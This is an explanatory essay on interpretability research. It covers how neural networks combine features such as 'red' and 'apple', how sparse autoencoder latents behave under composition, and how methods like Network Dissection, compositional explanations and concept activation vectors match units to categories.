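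An additive code can be functional in the same way. Suppose red is (1, 1) and apple is (1, −1) in a layer with two neurons. Their sum is (2, 0), so the second neuron is active for red alone but inactive for a red apple. The pattern for red is therefore not physically present in the pattern for a red apple. Both properties can still be recovered, because taking the dot product of the sum with either vector and halving the result gives 1.

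Aydede's *Language of Thought* describes the core of the connectionists' replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn as the claim that networks can have a combinatorial syntax and processes that are sensitive to it. The second half of that claim is the important one, because functional compositionality is easy to achieve if anyone may do the decoding. A clever enough person could recover "red" from almost any code that distinguishes red things from green ones. Russin and colleagues point out that it isn't enough for a compositional description to fit a language, because the speakers also have to use it.

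This also answers much of Fodor's complaint for directions in a network. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which is the same operation as measuring the input vector along a direction. If a later neuron's weights match the direction for red, the amount of red in the vector affects that neuron, even if no single earlier neuron stands for red.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, brought the issue into interpretability research. They argue that finding feature directions isn't enough without an understanding of how networks combine them to represent relations, and they survey the mechanisms that people have proposed, including tensor products. A plain sum can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". One way round this is to multiply each vector by a matrix for its role before adding:

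M(biter) · dog + M(bitten) · man

Each animal then has two directions, one for when it bites and one for when it is bitten. Someone looking for a single dog direction would find two, and might not realise they are related.

### Additive structure in models of pictures and text

Some of the clearest evidence for additive codes comes from models like CLIP, which turn pictures and captions into vectors in the same space so that a picture's vector is close to that of its caption. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) reports that the vectors for composite phrases are often well approximated by sums of what it calls "ideal words":

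vector(red apple) ≈ m + u(red) + u(apple)

Here m is the average vector for all the combinations. A natural way to calculate u(red) is to average the vectors for every red thing and subtract m. Twenty colours and 1,000 kinds of object make 20,000 combinations, which this scheme describes with 1,020 ideal words and one average. The approximation was useful for classifying and retrieving pictures by their combinations of properties.

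The paper also proves that a set of vectors decomposes exactly in this way if and only if the model treats the properties as independent once it has seen the picture. One direction of the proof is short. These models score a caption by multiplying the picture's vector v by the caption's vector, and the probability of the caption is proportional to the exponential of the score. If the caption's vector is a sum, the exponential splits into a product:

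exp(v·m + v·u(red) + v·u(apple)) = exp(v·m) × exp(v·u(red)) × exp(v·u(apple))

One factor depends on the colour and another on the object, and neither depends on both.

This is harmless for a picture of one red apple. But if the picture shows a red apple and a green ball, the model should give a probability of 1/2 to "red apple", 1/2 to "green ball", and 0 to "green apple" and "red ball". If colour and object are independent, the best it can do is give each colour and each object a probability of 1/2, and so 1/4 to each of the four captions. A perfectly additive code for captions thus brings back the binding problem. Real models fit such a code only approximately, and some of the departures from it may be useful.

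### Whether new combinations require an additive code

An additive code would explain how a network could recognise a red ball after seeing only red apples, green apples and green balls. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis and colleagues (2026) argue for the stronger claim that a vision model can generalise to new combinations only if it represents properties linearly and at right angles to one another.

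A small example shows why the angles between directions could matter. Suppose there are four objects, a red ball, a green ball, a red apple and a green apple. The green ball is at (0, 0), and red is the direction (1, 0). In one version, apple is the direction (0, 1), at right angles to red. In the other, it is (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with red. A standard kind of classifier learns to tell red objects from green ones by training on three of the four and placing its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. In both versions, it learns to compare the first number with a cut-off.

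| Object | First number, apple at right angles | First number, apple overlapping with red |
|---|---|---|
| Green ball (training) | 0 | 0 |
| Green apple (training) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Red apple (training) | 1 | 1.6 |
| Cut-off halfway between green and red | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Red ball (new) | 1, so red | 1, so "green" |

Both codes are perfectly additive, and in both the classifier labels every training example correctly. But when the directions overlap, the apple contributes part of the score that training set as the threshold for red, so a red ball scores just below it.

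The second code still contains the information. Subtracting 0.75 times the second number from the first gives 0 for both green things and 1 for both red ones. The classifier doesn't find this solution because the resulting boundary would be closer to the training examples than the one it chooses. So the requirement depends on both the representation and how a network learns to read it. A network with several more layers could also generalise from a code that isn't additive, for instance by first converting it into one that is. The example supports the idea that additive codes with separate directions make generalisation easy, but showing that they are necessary is harder.

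"One direction for red" is also too simple for colours. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how Llama 3.1 8B represents properties that vary continuously. Its vectors for colours lie on a curved surface, with hue running round in a circle and lightness along another dimension. When the researchers moved the model's activity smoothly from one point on such a surface to another, its answers changed smoothly too, so the shape affects what the model does. They generalise the additive code to allow for this:

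vector = (a point on the colour surface) + (a point on the surface for some other property) + …

Bhalla and colleagues adopt this as a working model without claiming that networks satisfy it. Properties still combine by addition, but each property no longer has to be a single direction. A red apple could still be represented as the sum of a colour and a kind of object, but red and crimson would be neighbouring points that would not need separate directions.

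### Yellow shovels

The closest test of the red-apple case, in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026), uses other nouns and adjectives. The paper starts from the fact that a yellow shovel is as much a shovel as any other. If an SAE's latents stand for properties, and properties combine by adding, then "yellow shovel" should activate roughly the latents for "shovel" together with those for "yellow", and none of the shovel latents should disappear.

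They took 200 nouns, gave each up to five adjectives for things like colour, size and condition, and put the phrases into the sentence "This is a …". Using existing SAEs for eight language models, they recorded which latents were active on the noun itself, first alone and then with the adjectives in front of it. Their measure is the share of latents that the adjectives switch off:

lost share = (latents active on "shovel" but not on the same word in "yellow shovel") ÷ (latents active on "shovel")

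If "shovel" activates 100 latents and 60 of them are still active in "yellow shovel", the lost share is 40%. In practice, the lost share was typically between 20% and 60%. The first adjective caused the largest loss, and adding four more raised the lost share by about 20 percentage points. Losses were smaller in early layers and levelled off at around 50% in deep ones, even with a single adjective.

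SAEs don't have to behave like this. Bolik and colleagues made artificial activation vectors by adding known directions and trained SAEs on them. When the SAEs were wide enough, the latents for two features together closely matched the latents for the two features separately, with overlap scores mostly between 0.8 and 1. Top-k SAEs, a common design, are an exception. They can't meet the prediction whatever the network does, because they keep a fixed number of latents active and each new latent has to displace an old one.

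One benign explanation for the missing latents is that the model had already used them. To check this, the researchers applied each SAE to the activity in earlier layers. In Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself, though the share was lower in early and late layers. Most of these latents were close to zero on the noun when they disappeared, so the adjective had not pushed them strongly negative. In Mistral-7B, by contrast, almost all were negative.

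Interference is another possibility. The directions for "yellow" and "shovel" may overlap slightly, so that adding one weakens the reading along the other. Bolik and colleagues simulated this by adding random mixtures of latent directions to the noun's vector. In the Gemma models, positive mixtures caused losses similar in size to those from real adjectives in some layers, mainly early and middle ones, but the losses from real adjectives grew with depth. They conclude that interference may contribute but can't explain the whole pattern. That seems right for random interference, but the direction for "yellow" isn't random and may overlap with what the model encodes about shovels more than a random mixture would.

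They also considered absorption, in which a specific latent, say for yellow tools, activates in place of a more general one. The Gemma SAEs use the Matryoshka design, which is meant to reduce absorption, but they lost latents at about the same rate as the others. However, the SAEs without that design came from different language models, which weakens this check. Comparing both designs on the same model would separate the effect of the SAE from the effect of the model.

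The result counts against the simple prediction, but the lost share covers every latent active on the noun, including any that have nothing to do with shovels. A latent might respond to a noun that comes straight after "a", and adding "yellow" would rightly switch it off because the noun no longer follows "a" directly. That would also help explain why the first adjective causes the largest loss. Other latents could stand for typical properties, such as the grey of a metal blade, which a yellow shovel may not have. An automatic test found the lost latents only slightly harder to describe than the surviving ones. To find out whether the model represents a yellow shovel as less of a shovel, we would want to know what happens to the latents specific to shovels.

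### Removing latents sixteen at a time

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, examined one prompt at a time to see whether the effects of its active latents add up in the model's output.

For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and one token, and removed the contributions of a random subset from the activation vector. Everything else stayed the same, including the part of the vector that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. They then measured a single number in the output, such as how strongly the model preferred the correct form of a verb. There are 65,536 possible subsets of 16 latents. The researchers sampled 384 of them for each prompt, fitted a simple formula to 256 and tested it on the other 128:

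output ≈ constant + sum of the separate effects of the latents that remain

The *additivity residual* is the share of the variation in the output that the best formula of this kind leaves unexplained. It is 0 if the effects add perfectly. The invented example below has two latents, for red and apple.

| Latents that remain | Output, purely additive | Output, small bonus for both | Output, only for both |
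|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Apple | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red and apple | 2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| **Additivity residual** | **0%** | **1.4%** | **33%** |

In the last column, the output depends entirely on both latents being present, as it would if a later neuron detected red apples. Even then, the latents' separate effects account for two-thirds of the variation, because each latent raises the output on average. A low residual is therefore weaker evidence for addition than it seems.

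Ma and colleagues tested three models on six tasks, including copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact. At the layers they used for the comparison, most of the variation was additive. The residual for the median prompt ranged from 1.5% to 8.2% across the 18 combinations of model and task.

Some of this would happen with any way of dividing up the vector. If the rest of the network responded linearly to small changes, every set of directions would have a residual of zero. Ma and colleagues therefore compared the SAE latents with random rotations, which replace the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them that span the same space and have the same total. The latents had lower residuals in all 18 settings, though sometimes only slightly. In Mistral-7B, the residual was 2.2% for latents and 12% for rotations on verb agreement, but 6.5% and 6.6% on a task about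 which number is greater.

Other results suggest that the rest of the network affects the residual. Residuals were lower in later layers in eight of nine comparisons, and rotations showed the same trend, as expected when less computation remains. Removing only half of each contribution also lowered the residual in eight of the nine settings tested.

The researchers next added a term for each of the 120 pairs of latents. This improved the predictions in all 18 settings and raised the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of subsets from 0.978 to 0.996. Adding the same number of randomly chosen three-way terms instead gave worse predictions than the pairs in every setting. The latents therefore do interact, and many of the interactions involve just two latents, but the separate effects had already put the subsets in nearly the right order.

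Steering, in which researchers *add* directions to change a model's behaviour, was much less additive. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B, spread over 16 layers, and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions with 1,024 combinations of them. A formula that summed the directions' separate effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and adding pairwise terms reduced this to 39%. These figures are for combinations that weren't used to fit the formula, so they include fitting errors as well as real interactions. The result is still a reason not to assume that directions used together will have the sum of their separate effects.

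### How the two results fit together

Bolik and colleagues' yellow shovel example seems to show that latents don't combine additively, while Ma and colleagues' removal of latents seems to show that they mostly do. These findings can both be true because Bolik and colleagues compared which latents are active on two different phrases, while Ma and colleagues measured the joint effect of latents already active on a single phrase.

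Suppose "shovel" activates latents 1, 2 and 3, and "yellow shovel" activates 1, 4 and 5. Two of the three original latents are no longer active, so the lost share is 67%. But if latents 1, 4 and 5 each raise the output by a fixed amount regardless of the other two, their effects still add, and the additivity residual for "yellow shovel" is zero.

A latent can disappear even when the activation vectors are exactly additive. Suppose a shovel latent is active whenever its reading is above 0.25. The shovel direction gives a reading of 0.3, and the yellow direction, which overlaps with it slightly, gives −0.1. The vector for a yellow shovel is the sum of the two, so its reading is 0.2 and the latent switches off because of the SAE's cut-off, even though the shovel direction in the model is unchanged. Bolik and colleagues think this kind of interference accounts for only part of their result, but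 because it can occur, we can't tell whether the model's own code is additive by counting active latents.

A more direct test would compare changes in the activation vectors themselves, without the SAE. If "yellow" adds a direction, then going from "shovel" to "yellow shovel" should change the vector in the same way as going from "bucket" to "yellow bucket". Repeating the removal experiment on phrases like these would also help, since none of the six tasks was about an object with two properties.

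### Adding terms for interactions

If latents sometimes interact, an SAE could represent the interactions explicitly. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, do this by changing how an SAE reconstructs an activation vector. An ordinary SAE adds up a direction for each active latent. PolySAE also adds a direction for each pair of active latents, and another for each group of three:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢ aᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢⱼ zᵢ zⱼ bᵢⱼ + (a similar term for triples)

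Here zᵢ is the activation of latent i, aᵢ is its direction, bᵢⱼ is the extra direction for the pair i and j, and λ₂ sets the weight of the pair terms. The extra direction is added only when both latents are active, because the product zᵢzⱼ is otherwise zero. Koromilas and colleagues present this as a practical relative of Smolensky's tensor products. With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, far too many for each to have its own direction. PolySAE instead builds all the pair directions from a shared set, typically of 64, so the SAE for GPT-2 Small is only about 3% larger.

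The main example for PolySAE is "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE could have a dedicated latent for Starbucks, which hides any connection to "star" and "coffee". Or it could activate separate latents for "star" and "coffee", but the same latents would activate on a text that happens to mention stars and coffee. PolySAE gives the pair its own direction, which can represent the company.

The researchers tested PolySAE on four language models with three kinds of SAE. When they classified texts, for instance by language or topic, using one latent at a time, PolySAE scored about 8% higher on average. They also asked GPT-4o-mini to judge 70,000 pairs of latents with a noticeable interaction. It scored 12% of them above 0.9 for matching the concept the two latents suggest together.

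Two of their other findings are weaker evidence about interactions than they seem. The strength of a pair's interaction has almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the two latents occur together, which Koromilas and colleagues take as a sign that the terms capture composition. But random interactions would also have a correlation near zero. The corresponding correlation for ordinary SAEs is 0.82, but it is calculated from the covariance of their activations, which is bound to be high for latents that often occur together.

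The steering test doesn't test PolySAE's interaction terms. The researchers chose 27 combinations, such as "Canada" and "oil" for the Keystone pipeline, and added the sum of the two latents' directions, aᵢ + aⱼ, to GPT-2's activity. They left out the pair's own direction, bᵢⱼ. PolySAE did better than an ordinary SAE on 21 of the 27 combinations. For example, GPT-2 completed a sentence about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL" when given PolySAE's directions and with "Trans Mountain" when given the ordinary SAE's. This shows that PolySAE learns better separate directions. If anything, a plain sum that leads to "Keystone" is evidence for an additive code.

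The reconstruction errors also suggest that properties combine by adding directions. PolySAE can do everything an ordinary SAE can, so if activation vectors contained much structure that plain sums miss, its extra terms should have reduced the error. In the published figures, the error fell in only 3 of the 12 comparisons and rose slightly in 7.

"Starbucks" is also an odd analogy for a red apple. A person who knows what stars and coffee are can't work out that Starbucks is a company. A network has to learn the connection separately, and a term that is active only when both latents are active is a sensible way to store it. In effect, the term is a conjunction detector inside the SAE's decoder. If a red apple is just something that is both red and an apple, representing it shouldn't require such a detector. On the additive view, the pair direction for "red" and "apple" should therefore be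 close to zero, while the one for "fake" and "gun" should not. Researchers could check this in a trained PolySAE.

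## How interpretability methods match a feature to a category

Researchers name a latent "red" or "Texas" after the inputs that activate it, and a wrong name can spoil a careful experiment. Ameisen and colleagues would have misplaced a step in Claude's addition circuit if they had named one latent from ordinary text alone.

The following example helps compare the main ways of naming a unit. Suppose a picture collection contains 50 red apples, 20 red tomatoes, 30 red balls and 50 green apples. A unit fires on 45 of the red apples, 15 of the tomatoes and nothing else. It might be a red-apple detector that makes mistakes, or a good detector for something slightly broader.

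### Looking at the strongest examples

The simplest method is to collect the inputs that activate a unit most and look for what they have in common. Barez and colleagues describe early examples from 2015 and 2016, in which researchers went through the neurons of language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. People still interpret SAE latents in practice by looking for patterns in the inputs that activate them most, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*.

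To check a label, researchers often show the strongest examples to paid raters and accept the label if the raters say it fits most of the examples. Suppose the unit in the example fires more strongly on apples than on tomatoes, so that its 15 strongest pictures are all red apples. The raters would accept "red apple", "apple" or "fruit". They never see the tomatoes, on which the unit fires weakly, or the green apples, on which it doesn't fire.

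Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested scores for this weakness. They started with a label that fits a unit well and made it too broad by adding it to randomly chosen inputs until it covered twice as many. A useful score should then fall. The score from the strongest examples is the share of them that have the label. It didn't fall for any unit, because extra labels can't lower it. A second test made the label too narrow by removing it from a random half of its inputs. Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests.

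### Labels written by a language model

Large networks have too many units for people to label by hand, so in 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues used a language model to label them. The model reads the examples that activate a unit most strongly, then writes a label. A model then uses the label to predict how active the unit will be on each token of new text. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

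This is a stricter standard than looking at the strongest examples, but a sampling shortcut removes much of the benefit. Most units are inactive on most inputs, and running the model on millions of tokens that don't activate the unit takes a lot of compute. Bills and colleagues therefore took half of the test inputs from the unit's strongest examples and the other half at random. Bricken and colleagues used the same kind of sample for SAE latents.

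The random half is too small to expose a label that is too broad. Suppose a category occurs in 1 input in 1,000 and a label wrongly covers another 1 in 1,000. The chance that 25 random inputs include any of the wrongly covered ones is about 2.5%. When Oikarinen and colleagues broadened the labels, the correlation fell for over 99% of units with ordinary random sampling, but only for about 60% with the mixed sample. They think this explains why an earlier study found that labels that scored very high on Bills and colleagues' measure did poorly on one that also penalises breadth.

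They also compared the scores on units whose function they knew, such as the neurons in an image classifier's last layer. They measured how reliably each score ranked the right label above wrong ones (1 is perfect). Correlation reached 0.88 with ordinary sampling and 0.66 with the mixed sample. The strongest examples alone reached 0.67. Correlation is therefore a good score if the test inputs include enough cases where a label could fail.

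### Overlap with labelled pictures

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced a score that doesn't depend on raters or a language model. They assembled Broden, a collection of pictures in which people or programs had labelled regions with about 1,200 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts, textures and 11 colours. A pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black" for a pixel on a black cat's leg.

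Bau and colleagues took the map of a unit's activations across a picture, stretched it to the picture's full size and treated the unit as firing wherever its activation was in its top 0.5% for the whole collection. They then compared the firing pixels with the pixels for every concept:

overlap = (pixels with both firing and the label) ÷ (pixels with either)

This is the *intersection over union*, or IoU. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the unit never fires where the label applies. The unit gets the label with the highest IoU and counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

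The apple example works in the same way if we count whole pictures instead of pixels. In the table, precision is the share of the unit's 60 firings that the label covers, and recall is the share of the label's pictures on which the unit fires. (Oikarinen and colleagues use these two words the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the firing.)

| Label | Pictures with the label | Firings covered | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
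|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Red | 100 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Red apple | 50 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Red and (apple or tomato) | 70 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

For "red apple", the feature fires on 45 pictures with the label, and 50 + 60 − 45 = 65 pictures have the label, make the feature fire, or both, so the overlap is 45 ÷ 65 = 0.69. Adding tomatoes to the label raises the overlap to 60 ÷ 70 = 0.86. Precision alone doesn't distinguish "red" from the label that includes tomatoes, and recall alone would rank "red apple" highest. Overlap falls when a label is too broad or too narrow, which is why it passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests.

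Real units score far below 0.69, partly because the cut-off for firing is fixed. If red covers 5% of all pixels and a unit fires on 0.5% of all pixels, their overlap can't exceed 0.005 ÷ 0.05 = 0.1, even if the unit fires only on red. The threshold of 0.04 is still low, and there are 1,200 labels to choose from, but an experiment by Bau and colleagues is evidence against the matches being due to chance. They rotated the activation space of one layer at random, which keeps all of its information but replaces each unit with a mixture of units. The number of distinct concepts that had a detector fell by 80%. If the matches were due to chance, the mixtures should have matched about as many concepts as the original units did.

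Raters were less impressed with the individual labels. For units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels in the last convolutional layer of one network and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% for labels that other people had written. Broden lacks words for much of what units in the early layers detect. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, objects more generally that the best label on a limited list may not be the correct one. *CoSy* (2024) notes that the method also needs pictures with labelled regions and applies mainly to convolutional networks.

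### Searching for a formula

A single-word label can't describe a unit that fires on red apples and red tomatoes. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) therefore use logical formulas as labels, combining concepts from the Broden dataset with AND, OR and NOT. They still score each label by how much the image regions it describes overlap with the regions where the unit fires.

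There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used *beam search*, which extends only the most promising candidates. The search scores each concept on its own and keeps the best 10. It then combines each of these with every concept, using each operator, and again keeps the best 10. It repeats this step until the formulas contain a set maximum number of concepts.

In the apple example, "red" has the highest score after the first step, at 0.60. The second step gives "red AND apple" with 0.69, but also "red AND NOT ball" with 0.86, because the only red things in the collection are apples, tomatoes and balls. The third step adds "(apple OR tomato) AND red" and "(red AND apple) OR tomato", which also score 0.86. The three formulas that score 0.86 mean different things, but in this collection they cover the same 70 pictures. Of the three, only "(red AND apple) OR tomato" would match a green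 tomato, and only "red AND NOT ball" would match a red car.

Mu and Andreas applied the search to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network that classifies scenes such as kitchens and coasts. Allowing up to 10 concepts per label instead of one raised the mean overlap from 0.059 to 0.099, a gain of 68%, and formulas longer than that added little. Some gain was inevitable, since a search that allows longer formulas can still choose the best short one. But individual cases suggest the formulas often correct a wrong label. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. A formula with three concepts raises this to 0.12, and one with 10 raises it to 0.17 by listing baseball stadiums, tennis courts, volleyball courts and other sports grounds, but not football fields.

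The formulas also differ more from unit to unit than single concepts do. "Pool table" was the best single-concept label for 15 of the units, and only 42% of the single-concept labels belonged to just one unit, compared with 97% of the formulas with up to three concepts. This is weak evidence for Mu and Andreas's conclusion that the units are specialised, because there are so many more formulas than single concepts that even slightly different units will rarely share one.

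They then inspected 128 of the units by hand and judged that 69% detected a meaningful combination, while 31% fired on at least some unrelated things. They sorted the 88 meaningful units into three groups:

| Kind of unit | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with related names | 50 | Towers, or bathrooms |
| Concepts that look alike but have unrelated names | 28 | cradle OR bus OR fire escape |
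| One concept except where another applies | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |

According to Mu and Andreas, the unit in the second row detects vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search produced a formula naming three kinds of object that have them. The unit may therefore detect something simple even though its formula has three parts.

They also used the formulas to predict mistakes. The unit for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole". When they coloured the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, the network's prediction changed to "grotto", as did those of several other networks. In a model that compares pairs of sentences, they found a neuron that fires when the second sentence contains the word "nobody". In a pair about three women preparing a meal, they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are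 cooking", and the model wrongly classified the pair as a contradiction. The formulas describe the units well enough to be useful, although an overlap of 0.099 leaves most of their activity unexplained.

### Whether the search finds the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula because it never returns to a candidate it has dropped. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) introduced estimates that speed up the search and guarantee that it finds the best formula within the beam, but a better one could still exist outside it.

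*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents the first method that always finds the formula, up to a chosen length, with the highest overlap. For each candidate, the method calculates a ceiling that the overlap of its extensions cannot exceed. If the ceiling is below a score that another formula is sure to reach, the method drops the candidate and all of its extensions. For example, "red AND apple" covers 45 of the unit's 60 firings. Adding ANDs and AND NOTs can only remove pictures, so the overlap along those branches cannot exceed 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. Another formula, "red AND NOT ball", already scores 0.86, so the search can skip those branches and extend "red AND apple" only with ORs.

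On Broden, the method took about an hour and a half per unit, roughly as long as the original beam search. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that checking every formula would take around 400 million hours. For three image networks, they found that beam search had missed the best formula for 9%, 23% and 39% of units. On average, the best formulas were only slightly better than the ones beam search had found. Where the two methods disagreed in the ResNet, the mean overlap was 0.073 for beam search's formulas and 0.077 for the best ones.

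The change in meaning can be larger than the change in score. For one unit, beam search gave "(table OR sink) AND white", with an overlap of 0.036, and the optimal formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with 0.040. Only the first formula requires the sinks to be white. For another unit, beam search gave "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the optimal method gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". These have the same overlap because the collection has no ball pit in a dining room. A reader of the beam search formula might conclude that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but nobody has tested this.

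A better search gives a formula that better describes where a unit fires, but the formula may not reveal the unit's components, because several formulas with different parts can describe the same firings equally well.

### Starting from the category

*Concept activation vectors* (CAVs) start with a category and look for a matching direction, whereas the methods so far start with a unit and look for a label. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced them in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To get a CAV for "red", a researcher collects pictures of red things and a set of random pictures, records a layer's activations for both, and trains a linear classifier on those activations to tell the two sets apart. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the red examples.

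Kim and colleagues also measured whether the direction matters to the network's answers. They calculated how much the score for a class, such as "fire engine", would change if the layer's activation vector moved slightly along the CAV:

sensitivity = (gradient of the class score) · (CAV)

The TCAV score is the share of fire-engine pictures with positive sensitivity. Even a random set of pictures yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues typically repeated the training 500 times with different random pictures and kept a concept only if its TCAV scores differed reliably from 0.5. By this test, the direction for red mattered for fire engines and the direction for stripes mattered for zebras.

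Many later researchers judged a CAV by how accurately its classifier recognised new examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed that this accuracy is weak evidence that a CAV represents its intended category. They trained a classifier to recognise horses from the activations of ResNet50, and collected pictures without horses that it misclassified as horses. They then trained a second classifier with these pictures as its positive examples and no pictures of horses. They did this for 148 kinds of object. On average, the first classifiers were 81% accurate on new pictures and the second ones 74%, where guessing would give 50%.

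The two directions were also similar, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. Some similarity was expected because the researchers had chosen the mistakes for scoring highly along the first direction. The mistakes may also share legitimate features with horses, such as four legs. But a classifier that can find horses without being trained on any is relying on things that accompany or resemble them. Likewise, a classifier trained on tomatoes could do well at finding red apples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend checking instead whether a direction responds to the part of the picture where the object is, and whether it is robust to changes in the picture.

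Concepts that occur together cause a related problem. If nearly all the apples in a training set are red, the direction for "apple" will probably include some red. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment on photographs of celebrities in which nearly everyone with a beard or a necktie was a man. The CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in almost the same direction, and adding the necktie direction to a model that generates faces also gave the faces moustaches. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that classifiers of this kind recovered known concepts about equally well until the correlation between pairs of concepts passed 0.5, and did worse after that.

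### From labels to mechanisms

Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of examples, and interpret a unit by comparing the inputs on which it fires with the examples that satisfy a label. They show that finding the best label for a unit and finding the best unit for a label can produce different matches. The unit in the apple example could be the best red-apple detector in its network, with an overlap of 0.69, even though "red apple" isn't its best label.

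Because these scores compare sets, they can't show how the network computes the unit's activity. The unit labeled "red AND (apple OR tomato)" could add the outputs of two stored templates, one for a ripe apple and one for a ripe tomato, rather than combine detectors for red, apple and tomato. The number of parts in the formula also depends on the list of concepts. If Broden had a single word for both red apples and red tomatoes, the same unit would get a one-word label with an overlap of 0.86.

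A one-word label doesn't show that a feature is built without part detectors. The car detector in InceptionV1 could naturally be labeled "car", but its weights combine the outputs of detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as causal proof, or the lack of a formula as proof that a network doesn't encode a concept.

Changing only an object's colour is a useful first test. If the red apples in a collection are mostly in bowls and the green ones mostly on trees, a unit that responds to bowls will look like a red-apple detector. Recolouring the apple in a single photograph reveals the mistake, because the unit still responds to the bowl. Räz recommends artificial pictures for such tests because the researcher controls what varies. But a stored template of a red apple also stops matching when the apple turns green, so the test shows that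 the unit depends on colour, not that it depends on a detector for red. Similarly, colouring the water blue confirmed that colour affected the network's answer, but not that the unit for non-blue water gets input from a detector for blue.

To test the mechanism claim, researchers have to change activity in an earlier layer and see how the unit responds. The table shows the results to expect if that layer has a direction for red, both when the unit uses that direction and when it doesn't.

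| Test | Unit built from detectors for red and for the shape of the fruit | Unit built from templates for ripe apples and ripe tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with "red and (apple or tomato)" | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Recolour a red apple green | Stops firing | Stops firing |
| Show a red apple and remove the red direction | Stops firing | Keeps firing |
| Show a green apple and add the red direction | Starts firing | Stays silent |

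The experiments on Claude's arithmetic had this form. Kim and colleagues' sensitivity measure could serve as a quick version of such an experiment, with the unit's activation in place of the class score. A positive value would mean that strengthening the red direction in the earlier layer would make the unit more active. It wouldn't show that the network relies on the red direction for ordinary red apples, so we would still need to remove the direction to test that.

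The result would depend on having the right direction. A CAV trained on red apples and random pictures might include the shape of an apple, and removing it would then stop the unit from firing whether or not the network has a separate detector for red. Researchers would do better to train the direction on many kinds of object, each in red and in other colours, and to check that it also picks out red balls. They should also check that they can still read the apple's shape from the layer after removing the direction. If the unit keeps firing, the templates are not the only explanation, because the network may also represent red along a second direction the researchers missed.

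## Whether sparse autoencoders find the parts or the combinations

Researchers often take a direction for red from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of training a classifier on labelled pictures. This works only if the SAE has a latent for red. An SAE can have latents for red triangles and red circles but none for red, even when the network it was trained on represents every coloured shape by adding a colour direction to a shape direction. A latent for red apples may therefore reflect how the network represents red apples, or only how the SAE divides up the network's activations.

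### Why one latent can cost less than two

SAE training minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the latents' activations. Suppose a network represents red as (1, 0) and triangle as (0, 1), so a red triangle is (1, 1). A red latent and a triangle latent can reconstruct this vector exactly, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) can also reconstruct it exactly, but with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so the combined latent gives the lower loss.

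A combined latent lowers the penalty even when the two directions aren't at right angles. Each active latent adds a step along its own direction, and the penalty is the total length of the steps. The shortest route to any vector is a straight line, so the exact reconstruction with the lowest penalty uses one latent that points in the vector's direction. Some SAEs limit the number of active latents instead of penalising the sum of their activations. This limit also favours combined latents, because using one in place of two leaves room for another latent.

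The number of latents limits how many combinations an SAE can learn. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents might learn one for each colour and one for each shape. With nine latents, it could learn one for each combination and lower the sparsity penalty, so the larger SAE would describe the network less in terms of the network's own components. Adding more colours and shapes increases the number of combinations faster than the number of components (five colours and three shapes give 15 combinations but 8 components), and a latent for a rare combination reduces the penalty very little. We should therefore expect combined latents mainly for common combinations, such as red apples.

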